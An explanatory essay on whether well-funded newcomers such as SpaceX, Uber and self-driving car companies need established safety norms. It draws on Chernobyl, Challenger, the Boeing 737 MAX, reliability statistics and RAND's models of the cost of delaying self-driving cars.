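# Well-funded newcomers and the safety norms of established industries, from rockets and self-driving cars to frontier AI

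## Safety regimes, safety culture and what it means to reject them

Aviation, deep-sea diving, road transport and banking all have safety rules that are older than many of the companies now working in them. Regulators and engineers wrote many of those rules after accidents. In recent decades, well-funded companies with new methods have entered these industries, and some of their leaders have argued that the old rules should not apply to them. The same argument now arises over frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In each case, the question is whether a company with enough money and better methods needs the old safety rules.

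A newcomer is a company that enters an industry whose safety rules and habits took shape before it arrived. An incumbent is a company that was already established there. An industry's safety regime is the set of laws, standards, inspections and liability rules that govern safety in it, most of which anyone can look up. Safety culture is the set of shared habits that shape how an organisation treats hazards, bad news and dissent, and it is harder to observe.

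The term "safety culture" comes from the international inquiry into Chernobyl. On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test of its electrical systems. Four months later more than 500 experts from 62 countries met in Vienna at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's advisory group on nuclear safety, INSAG, wrote up the results in the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). Electrical rather than nuclear specialists had initiated the test and supplied its procedures, and the staff seem to have assumed that it would not affect the reactor's safety. INSAG concluded that good formal procedures were necessary but needed the support of a "nuclear safety culture".

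The group did not define the phrase until five years later, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991). It defined safety culture as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensure safety issues at a nuclear plant receive "the attention warranted by their significance" as an overriding priority. Safety culture has two parts, a framework that management is responsible for and the attitude of staff at all levels in working within it. INSAG admitted that experts did not agree on the meaning, and they still do not. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a guide from the British rail industry's safety body, lists several rival definitions, the plainest being "the way we do things around here".

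"Safety culture" is a loose term, so organisations can easily claim to have one. INSAG expected every organisation to read its description and answer, "But this is what we do already". It therefore suggested looking for outward signs, such as whether staff follow the procedure when a quicker way is available, whether managers reward output alone, and whether they punish mistakes in a way that teaches people to hide them.

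In 1992, after receiving new Soviet evidence, INSAG revised its account of the accident. It had accused the operators of running the reactor below a forbidden power level, but *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992) acknowledged that no such prohibition had existed. INSAG still criticised the operators, but it now put more weight on the design and the regulator. The control rods had a fault that could raise the reactor's power at the moment of shutdown. Staff at another Soviet plant had discovered this in 1983, but nobody had corrected it. INSAG added that Soviet regulations contained many of the requirements of a safety culture, but that nobody enforced them. A safety regime can therefore exist without a safety culture, and the existence of a rule is weak evidence of how people behaved.

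### The common tools

Different industries have arrived at much the same tools. The most basic is hazard analysis before use, in which the makers list what could go wrong, decide where they can prevent it, and monitor those points. A soup cannery, for example, treats bacteria that survive cooking as a hazard, sets a minimum temperature and heating time, and records both for every batch, so it does not have to rely on testing finished cans. Food companies call the method Hazard Analysis Critical Control Point (HACCP). According to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *HACCP*, the Pillsbury Company developed it in the 1960s for the American space programme, so it did not begin as a habit of an old industry. US regulators first imposed it in 1973, on makers of low-acid canned food. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* recounts that twenty years later, an outbreak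 of food poisoning led the meat and poultry industries to lobby for regulation themselves so that they could win back their customers.

Independent assurance means checking by people who do not answer to those who built the product. Under US law, an outside laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must test all toys and other children's products that fall under a federal safety requirement. For certain products meant for adults, the manufacturer's own testing programme is enough. INSAG called independent technical review a cornerstone of a satisfactory safety regime, and judged that it would surely have exposed the faults in the Chernobyl design.

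Under self-certification, a manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules, whereas prior approval requires an outside authority to agree before anyone may sell or use the product. The United States uses both approaches on its roads. Learners must pass a driving test before they can drive alone, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, does not approve cars before sale. Its *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2025) explains that the manufacturer certifies the car and must exercise "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA then tests some vehicles for compliance. Self-certification still leaves a good deal of outside control, through spot tests, recalls and fines, but most of it comes after the product is in use.

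A safety case is more demanding than a certificate. The UK Ministry of Defence, in ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. In England, the person accountable for a block of flats at least seven storeys or 18 metres high must prepare a safety case report. Under the government's guidance, *Preparing a safety case report*, it covers how the building is constructed, how fire could spread or the structure fail, what the owner does about each danger, and which recommendations the owner has not acted on and why. Oil companies came under a similar duty after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people on a North Sea platform. According to Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, the first of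 the inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. This puts the burden of proof on the operator. A safety case suits new technology because its argument need not assume a familiar design, but it works only if its reader is competent to find the flaws.

Buildings and machines change after the argument is written down, so an organisation also needs a safety management system, meaning standing procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility for them and checking the controls. The same block of flats would need a named fire safety manager, a timetable for inspecting the fire doors, and someone to make sure that plumbers reseal any fire-resistant wall they drill through. Such systems are still spreading in American aviation, and the Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026) lists the continuing introduction of wider requirements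 among the year's main safety issues.

The last tool is near-miss reporting. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, as when a cook slips on a wet kitchen floor and catches hold of the counter. If the cook reports it, the manager can put down a mat before someone falls, but a cook who expects blame may keep quiet. US aviation has dealt with that fear since 1976 by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish. The Federal Aviation Administration asked NASA to run the scheme. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the aircraft owners' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's reason, which was that its own enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using" the scheme. Reporting is voluntary and confidential. According to the scheme's bulletin, *CALLBACK*, NASA receives more than 10,000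 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The Soviet nuclear industry had no working equivalent. A 1975 accident at a Leningrad reactor had already exposed weaknesses in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, but the Chernobyl operators did not know the nature or causes of that accident.

### What a newcomer can reject, and on what grounds

A company that "rejects safety norms" may be doing one of several things, some much more serious than others. It may reject a particular rule, such as a requirement for a part that its design does not have. It may accept the rule's aim but reject the usual way of showing safety, for example by offering flight data where the regulator expects calculations. Or it may reject outside challenge, so that nobody outside its own chain of command sees the evidence, questions it and has the authority to refuse approval.

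Rejecting a rule or a method can be legitimate, and established regimes allow for it. Under the ASEMS Online guidance, a defence project that already holds data meeting well-known standards may give a reasoned argument for reducing other analyses and independent tests, but someone still reviews the argument and can reject it. Refusing to be challenged is more serious, because it removes the means of discovering that rejecting a rule or method was a mistake. INSAG wanted organisations to bring in competent people from outside the normal chain of command, and it listed inviting external scrutiny among the things that foster a good attitude in staff. Observers may find the two kinds of refusal hard to tell apart, because a company can present its refusal to be challenged as a dispute over one outdated rule. Useful questions are who outside the company saw the test results and what happened to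 employees who objected.

Companies that want an exemption usually give one of four grounds.

Newcomers often reject a rule on the ground that legislators wrote it for another technology, and sometimes this is plainly true. In a 2020 Federal Register notice on vehicles with novel designs, NHTSA confirmed that manufacturers need not design a vehicle so that the agency's test procedures can be run on it. The manufacturer must still certify that the vehicle meets the standards, but there may no longer be an outside check. INSAG also warned regulators against stifling innovation by insisting only on approaches used in the past. But the hazard behind a rule can remain after its wording becomes obsolete. A car without a brake pedal still has to stop, even though a rule about brake pedals no longer fits it.

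A company may instead claim that its own method is as safe as the established one. The dispute is then about evidence, and its outcome depends on who judges the claim and whether they are allowed to see the method's failures as well as its successes.

The bolder claim that the company's people and resources make the check unnecessary is only partly right. INSAG counted experienced staff and adequate funding among the requirements of a safety culture, and money does buy good engineers, better instruments and time. But it doesn't give the company's own experts distance from the work. The people who designed a system share its assumptions, and a second expert on the same payroll, with the same deadline, may well share them too. The claim also relies on evidence about the designers rather than the design itself.

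Finally, a company may argue that delay does more harm than good. This can be correct. Suppose that a new medical device would save 100 lives a year, and that an outside review would delay it by one year. Counted in lives, the review is worth having only if it prevents more than 100 expected deaths, for instance by catching a defect that has a one in ten chance of being present and would kill more than 1,000 people. In practice nobody knows these figures well, and the company supplying them has its own reasons to hurry. The ASEMS Online guidance allows a project to pass a milestone with safety information missing, under stated limits on use, but warns against rushing the choice of limits under pressure to reach the milestone.

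### Five questions, and a problem of selection

Five questions make it possible to compare companies as unlike as SpaceX, Uber and the operator of the Titan submersible.

1. What did the company decline: a rule, a method or outside challenge?
2. What did it offer instead?
3. Who could stop it? This may be a regulator, but also an insurer, a customer or an employee.
4. What happened, near misses and uneventful years included?
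5. What changed afterwards, in the company and in the rules?

The answers depend heavily on which companies one studies. Suppose 100 newcomers refuse outside review, 100 accept it, and five in each group have a fatal accident. Someone who studies only the ten disasters will find a refusal in five of them, and each time it will look like a cause. They would have to study the other 190 companies to see that refusal was just as common among those without an accident. Studying famous disasters makes the bias worse, because an ignored warning helps make a disaster famous.

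INSAG assumed that practices at Chernobyl were typical of Soviet nuclear plants. If so, the same poor habits prevailed at reactors that did not explode. The habits may well have been necessary for the accident, but they cannot explain why it happened at that reactor and not another.

Choosing only successes misleads in the opposite direction. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was, in the words of the 1986 IAEA report, "the most successful" of its type, and the 15 reactors of that type had together run for about 100 reactor-years. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, a rate as high as about 3/*n* per trial is still compatible with the record at 95 per cent confidence. So 100 reactor-years without a destroyed core could not rule out a rate of three per 100 reactor-years, which across 15 reactors is roughly one disaster every two years.

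A fair comparison therefore has to include newcomers that rejected an old rule and did well, and incumbents that failed under the regime they had developed in, as the Soviet nuclear industry did. A few selected cases still cannot be used to estimate an accident rate, but they can show how rejecting a rule led to harm or, where no harm occurred, what served in place of the missing safeguard.

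## The view that safety norms hold lessons newcomers will repeat

Many safety engineers, and many sociologists who study accidents, would advise a newcomer to keep an industry's safety norms until it understands what each one is for. They argue that complex systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and that organisations get used to warning signs. Older companies learned this from accidents that a new company has not yet had, and a few years without an accident will not show that the new company is safe.

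### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers traditionally thought of an accident as a chain of failures, in which one part breaks, then another, and someone gets hurt. They tried to prevent accidents with better parts and backups for the important ones. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that this is no longer enough, especially where software is involved, because safety is a property of the whole system and not of its components. Testing a valve can show whether it is reliable, meaning that it does what its specification requires, but whether the plant is safe depends on how the valve affects everything around it.

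*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. As the landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced stray signals. The software engineers understood such signals to mean that the craft had landed, so their program shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Testing the legs and the software more thoroughly on their own would not have helped, because each worked as specified and the fault lay in the combination.

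Decisions can combine in the same way. When a ferry capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, different people had designed the ship and the harbour, planned the loading and set the timetable, and none of them knew how their choices affected the others. A company can therefore hire excellent engineers and still build something dangerous. Hazard analysis and outside review are ways to look for bad combinations, and an old rule may exist because somebody has already found one.

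The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a darker conclusion from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In his theory, systems are prone to accidents if they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because he thought them inevitable in such systems. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds complexity. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that nobody should build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic.

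In Perrow's view, a company that followed every safety norm would still have accidents, which is little comfort to newcomers or incumbents. Dulac and colleagues think he is too pessimistic. Engineers can remove a hazard altogether, simplify the design or loosen the links between its parts. They can also add protections that work whatever causes the accident, such as lifeboats on a ship.

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, answered Perrow by pointing to organisations that do dangerous work for long periods with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, and called them high-reliability organisations. They credited four habits for the good safety records. Everyone in the organisation agrees that safety and performance both come first. Trained people on the spot can act without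 asking permission, so even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. The organisation studies near misses as well as accidents, and it duplicates equipment and checks. If these habits explain the good records, accidents are not inevitable and a newcomer could copy them.

Dulac and colleagues doubt that this answers Perrow, because those organisations were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather. The high-reliability researchers themselves described people with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". A company with a new technology has no such knowledge, and it may not be able to wait. The habits are still worth copying, but nobody should expect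 them to work as well with an unfamiliar machine.

The space shuttle was an unfamiliar machine throughout its career. More than 4,000 of its components could destroy it if they failed, though some only if a backup failed too. At any time, more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems.

### How a warning becomes routine

On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), but their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the temperature at liftoff was 36°F (2°C).

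The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. After reading the records in the National Archives, she concluded that NASA had a clear procedure for such decisions and had consistently followed it. She called what had gone wrong the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept something their own standards once treated as a fault.

The booster's designers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings. When engineers found erosion on a returned booster, they studied it, made a repair and judged the next flight safe. Often the next flight came back with less damage or none, which seemed to confirm that the repair had worked. Sometimes the damage was worse, but the circumstances were so unusual that they seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually erosion was so common that engineers took it as a sign that the booster was behaving as predicted.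 Vaughan, in *System Effects*, a later chapter on NASA's two shuttle disasters, describes these signals as mixed, weak and finally routine. NASA waived its own requirements for the O-rings. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that the agency "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Each decision was a small step from the one before, so nobody had to approve a large departure from the original standard.

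NASA's formal checks did not stop the slide. Before each launch, the agency held a four-level Flight Readiness Review in which participants were supposed to challenge each other, but the upper levels relied on the project engineers' analysis and ended up ratifying it. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and could not run their own tests. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference the night before Challenger's launch.

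The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, compared NASA's reliance on earlier flights to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. Vaughan, quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, objects that nobody was playing Russian roulette, because analysis and later successes had convinced the engineers that it was safe to fly. The two positions are compatible, since Feynman was judging an inference and Vaughan was describing the people who made it, and a bad inference is more dangerous when conscientious people find it convincing.

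The Presidential Commission and Vaughan disagree more seriously about who knew what. The commission wrote that the people who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings, and would probably have stopped had they known all the facts. Vaughan answers that everyone at the agency knew about the problem but had come to see it as tolerable. If the commission was right, better reporting should have fixed the problem. NASA improved its records and admitted engineers to every level of the readiness review, but in 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, with seven more people, after insulating foam struck the wing. Foam had been coming off the fuel tank for years, and NASA had become used to that as well. This favours Vaughan, but it is an imperfect test because NASA never gave its new safety office the direct authority that the commission had demanded.

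NASA was an incumbent, so the O-ring case does not show that newcomers are worse. It is plausible that a company without settled standards has less to measure its own drift against, but Vaughan's evidence does not establish this.

### What a clean record can prove

Before Challenger, NASA had launched the shuttle 24 times without losing one. Feynman's *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle* found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The rule of thumb already applied to the Chernobyl reactors shows that 24 flights without a loss were little evidence of which estimate was closer.

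Suppose that every trial, whether a flight or a mile of driving, has the same probability *p* of disaster, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a disaster is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below *p*, one needs a clean run so long that a system with a rate of *p* would manage it no more than one time in 20:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05

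Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3, and when *p* is small the denominator is very close to −*p*. So *n* must be at least about 3/*p*.

Twenty-four flights without a loss ruled out only loss rates worse than about 1 in 8. NASA would have needed about 300,000 such flights to support the managers' figure. It flew the shuttle 135 times in all and lost two orbiters.

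In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least that safe. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles when the report came out.

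The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum that assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. Showing that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take about 11 billion miles. More common events require much less driving, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. These distances are also hardest to reach for a company that has not yet deployed its product. A fleet of 3,000 cars at the same pace could cover 275 million miles in about five months, but the public would be exposed to the cars before their safety had been shown.

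Littlewood and Strigini (1993) had made the general argument 23 years earlier in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If all we know about a program is that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. Civil aviation requires less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. The record alone would give even odds of a billion failure-free hours only after a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

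Most of the confidence in such a system must therefore exist before it goes into service and rest on things like a simple design, small changes to trusted designs and separate safety mechanisms. This is perhaps the best argument for safety norms. It explains why a regulator would ask how a company built its system even if the system has never failed.

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but software companies change theirs constantly. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, showed that the old version's record is not always a cautious guide to the new version's reliability, even when the new version is certainly better.

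For example, suppose an old program was equally likely to be flawless or to fail once in 10 uses, and a new version is equally likely to be flawless or to fail once in 1,000 uses. After 100 successful tests, an assessor could almost rule out the old program's fault and would put its failure rate at roughly 1 in 376,000. The new program's rarer fault could easily go undetected in 100 tests, so its expected failure rate would be about 1 in 2,100. An assessor who applied the old program's odds to the new one would be far too optimistic.

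An old safety record can keep some of its value after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) analyses a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can stand in for about 120 summer ones. Old evidence is harder to reuse when the software changes. For machine-learning components, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) judges that data from earlier versions is probably unusable, because nobody can explain the models well enough to say what has carried over.

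In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that logs which count failures without recording their type can lead to "dangerously optimistic" conclusions. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) concedes that the assumption of constant conditions is normally false, but he still finds the calculation useful because a claim that the evidence cannot support even under ideal conditions is plainly overoptimistic.

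### Predictions, and the incumbents that failed

If this view is right, we would expect newcomers that reject an industry's norms to run into hazards the industry already knew about. Accidents from hazards that no old rule covered would count against it. Newcomers should also be more likely than incumbents to dismiss warnings from people with experience in the industry, because a run of successes makes the warnings look out of date. After a serious accident, we would expect them to adopt many of the norms they had rejected. This last prediction is the easiest to confirm and the least informative, since a company may adopt a norm to satisfy a regulator or a court, whether or not the norm would have prevented the accident.

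One objection is that norms preserve obsolete practice along with useful lessons. Littlewood and Strigini, who also have doubts about operating records, give an example from space flight, where slow certification helped keep old computers in use. These had so little memory that programmers could make less use of modern methods. They add that the aviation rules of the time prescribed good practice and documentation for software because nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate. A method's long success doesn't prove much either. By their formula, if a method has worked in all of eight projects, someone with no other information should give it a 90% chance of working in the next, which is far too low for an aircraft. The evidence for an incumbent's procedures is therefore limited in the same way as the evidence from a newcomer's operating record.

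Some claims that established safety practices are obsolete misdescribe those practices. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) replied to the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel that his account of how engineers now prevent accidents had little or no resemblance to the past 70 years of practice. But following a procedure that seems sound can also do harm. Dulac and colleagues note that the operators at Three Mile Island contributed to the accident by doing what they had been trained to do.

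Boeing is the hardest case for defenders of the norms. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control. The software did what its designers had specified, much as in Leveson's account. Boeing had a century of experience and an elaborate approval process. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversaw that process but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

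Defenders reply, with considerable justification, that Boeing departed from the norms. Employees who check their own employer's work do not provide independent assurance. Boeing's pilot manuals did not explain MCAS, and in 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about it. It is less clear that relying on a single sensor was a departure, because Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as a problem that pilots would quickly correct, and the rules allowed a single sensor for hazards of that class. The reply is even weaker for NASA, where Vaughan found that staff were convinced they had followed all the rules.

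The claim that accidents happen when companies break safety norms cannot be tested if "the norms" means whatever would have prevented the accident. Any disaster would then count as a lapse, and any newcomer that did well would count as having followed the norms in substance. Defenders of the claim therefore need to find the norm in documents or designs that predate the accident, identify the breach without relying on the outcome, and check how common the same breach was in organisations that had no accident. A verdict of "poor safety culture" based only on the crash meets none of these requirements. Criticism of the Boeing 737 MAX for relying on a single sensor for MCAS meets at least the first, because Boeing's KC-46 military tanker already had a version of MCAS that used two.

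## The view that testing and data can replace established norms

Many founders of new companies, and the policy analysts who side with them, believe that a company learns more about safety from testing and using its product than from rules that others wrote for older products. They expect more failures at first but argue that caution also causes deaths.

### Four arguments for the newcomers

One argument is that breaking real hardware exposes faults that calculations miss. Elon Musk said in an interview about his rocket company, SpaceX, "If things are not failing, you are not innovating enough" (quoted in Inverse). In July 2017, SpaceX was preparing the first flight of Falcon Heavy, which had to ignite 27 engines at once. Musk said this was "really difficult to test on the ground" and that he would count it as a win if the rocket got far enough from the launch pad not to damage it (Fortune,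 2017).

The Mars Polar Lander partly supports this argument, because a company that could afford to crash several cheap landers would probably have found the fault. Cheap tests are much less useful for finding rare faults. Twenty flights have an 88 per cent chance of exposing a fault that occurs on one flight in ten, but only a 2 per cent chance of exposing one that occurs on one flight in a thousand.

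Newcomers also expect companies whose fleets record everything to learn faster than committees. When one human driver has a near miss, other drivers learn nothing from it, but a self-driving car company can use the recording to improve every car it runs. Techdirt's *Slowing Down Driverless Cars Would Be A Fatal Mistake* (2018) made this case for testing on public roads, which it credited with "speeding up the feedback loop". Regulators are slower. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, cites NHTSA's statement that making a rule generally takes longer than using any of its other tools. Still, an organisation can record a problem without learning from it, as NASA did with the O-rings.

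Another complaint is that rules based on an old design can block a safer one. Under American vehicle standards, a manufacturer may need an exemption to leave out equipment that only a human driver would use, yet Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that the standards do not address automated driving systems at all. RAND described a proposal in Congress to allow exemptions for vehicles that were at least as safe overall as ordinary ones. Judging vehicles by their overall safety rather than their equipment seems sensible, but somebody would still have to measure that safety.

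Some complaints about old rules are not about safety. In September 2024, the FAA did not expect to license the fifth flight of SpaceX's Starship rocket until late November. SpaceX said the rocket had been ready since early August and blamed "superfluous environmental analysis" (*SpaceX's Starship won't be licensed to fly again until late November*, 2024). The company may have been right, but a dispute over environmental review is poor evidence that safety rules are obsolete.

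Finally, incumbents can use rules to keep rivals out. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer has made this argument for more than a decade. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) complained that taxicab commissions across the country had tried to stop Uber and Lyft from offering people a better service. In testimony to Congress in September 2025, he quoted the warning that "paperwork favors the powerful", because only companies with resources will get through it.

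That is a good reason to examine who lobbied for a rule, but a rule that protects incumbents may still prevent accidents. A taxi licence, for example, can limit competition and also keep dangerous drivers off the road. The argument is even weaker for well-funded newcomers, which can afford the paperwork. When SpaceX complained about delays, an FAA official replied that the company already got most of the agency's licensing resources because it conducted most of the operations, according to The Space Review.

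### Permissionless innovation

Thierer calls his position "permissionless innovation". He holds that governments should allow experiments with new technologies and business models by default, and deal with any problems later. He would require anyone who wants to stop an experiment to make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that their invention is harmless.

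Much of the reasoning comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who criticised what he called "trial without error". He argued that if people must know how an action will turn out before they take it, they cannot act, and hazards that a new method might have reduced will go on causing harm. Thierer adds that the benefits lost to a ban are hard to see. The United States barred commercial use of the internet until 1989, and people discovered what the ban had prevented only after it ended.

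Thierer does not propose to abolish regulation. In Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), he prefers flexible remedies after harm occurs and informal "soft law" such as industry codes of conduct. He also concedes that neither his side nor its opponents have produced a widely shared definition of technological harm. His 2014 book makes an exception for extreme harms that directly threaten people's physical well-being. He described a narrower exception in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, where he saw stronger grounds for precaution if a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic".

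The 2014 exception could cover rockets, submersibles and cars, since they can all threaten life directly. But few accidents would qualify under the later version if a harm must meet all five of its tests. NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100. Such a loss would be catastrophic and irreversible, but hardly "highly probable". Thierer developed his case largely from information technology, where failed experiments rarely kill anyone.

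*Regulating Robotaxis* argues that putting off regulation also creates a political problem, because rules become harder to impose once a product is popular. It gives the example of Uber, which established itself before governments could enforce existing rules or write new ones. Countries differ over how long to wait. In 2022, American and European delegates to a United Nations road safety forum accepted the same sentence about considering scientific evidence but interpreted it differently. The Americans took it to mean that regulation should follow real-world data, and the Europeans that regulation should come first.

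### Musk's rule for requirements

Musk applies a similar presumption inside his companies. Confino (2023), in *During ‘the most concentrated pain’ in his life, Elon Musk saved Tesla*, traces it to Tesla in 2017 and 2018, when the company was struggling to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week. Musk told employees to question every requirement (including safety regulations), delete any part or process they could, simplify what was left, speed it up, and only then automate it.

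Musk wants each requirement to come with the name of a person, and says employees should never accept one from "the safety department". According to Everyday Astronaut (2021), his reason is that only a person can explain why a requirement exists. He expects some deletions to be mistakes, and thinks employees who end up restoring less than 10 per cent of what they removed have not removed enough. Farnam Street's *The Busy Persons Algorithm For Solving Problems* quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk for the corollary that only the laws of physics are rules and "everything else is a recommendation".

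This approach has considerable merit. People apply a rule badly when nobody can tell them its purpose, and a named owner can say which hazard it addresses. But the engineer who wrote an old safety rule after an accident may have retired or died, while the hazard remains. The 10 per cent test also works only if a bad deletion soon causes trouble. A car missing a bolt it needs may rattle within a week, but employees could remove a safeguard against a rare fire and notice nothing for years.

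Musk's last step raises the same problem. In CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Reveals His 5-Step Engineering Protocol* (2021), he says that a factory should remove tests during production once it has diagnosed the problems and most products pass at the end of the line. Canneries, by contrast, monitor the heating of every batch. Musk's approach suits faults that a final test reliably catches. Confino reports Isaacson's figure that Tesla's injury rate was 30 per cent higher than the rest of the car industry's, but this does not show that deleting requirements caused the injuries.

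### The cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, gives the most careful version of the argument about delay. It compares two policies for self-driving cars. One allows consumers to use the cars when they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates deaths in each year with and without self-driving cars. The model does not predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how quickly the cars will improve. The user supplies those assumptions, along with others such as the growth in travel and whether owners can upgrade older cars.

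Leaving aside changes in travel and in human driving, the arithmetic for one year is roughly

lives saved = *D* × *s* × *i*

where *D* is the number of road deaths expected without self-driving cars, *s* is the share of miles that the cars drive, and *i* is the fraction by which they are safer than people. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars covered 5 per cent of the miles and were 10 per cent safer, they would save about 185 lives a year. At 80 per cent of the miles and 90 per cent safer, they would save about 26,600.

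Kalra and Groves ran 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10 per cent better | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80 per cent of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

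In the long run, waiting did not save more lives in any of the futures. The two policies saved about the same number of lives in the best case for waiting, and in the worst case waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

Early release saves more lives mainly because it brings forward the later years, when the cars are common and very safe. The same arithmetic could justify releasing cars that are worse than human drivers. If the cars were 10 per cent more dangerous and drove 5 per cent of the miles for 15 years, they would cause about 2,800 extra deaths. Reaching the mature stage six weeks sooner would offset those deaths. Kalra and Groves did not propose this, but the example shows that their result depends little on how safe the cars are at release.

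The result therefore depends on the assumption that the cars need wide deployment to improve. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that waiting would do little harm if the cars could improve quickly without it, but thought this implausible. It looks more plausible now. Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, reports 91 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to the Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026). That is close to the strictest threshold in the RAND comparison, although it concerns injuries rather than deaths. Waymo did learn on public roads, but with its own fleet in a limited number of cities and without selling cars to consumers.

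A regulator would also struggle to apply the 10 per cent threshold. Kalra's earlier work with Paddock implied that confirming even a 20 per cent lower death rate would take billions of miles of driving, and RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a self-driving car was safer than a human driver.

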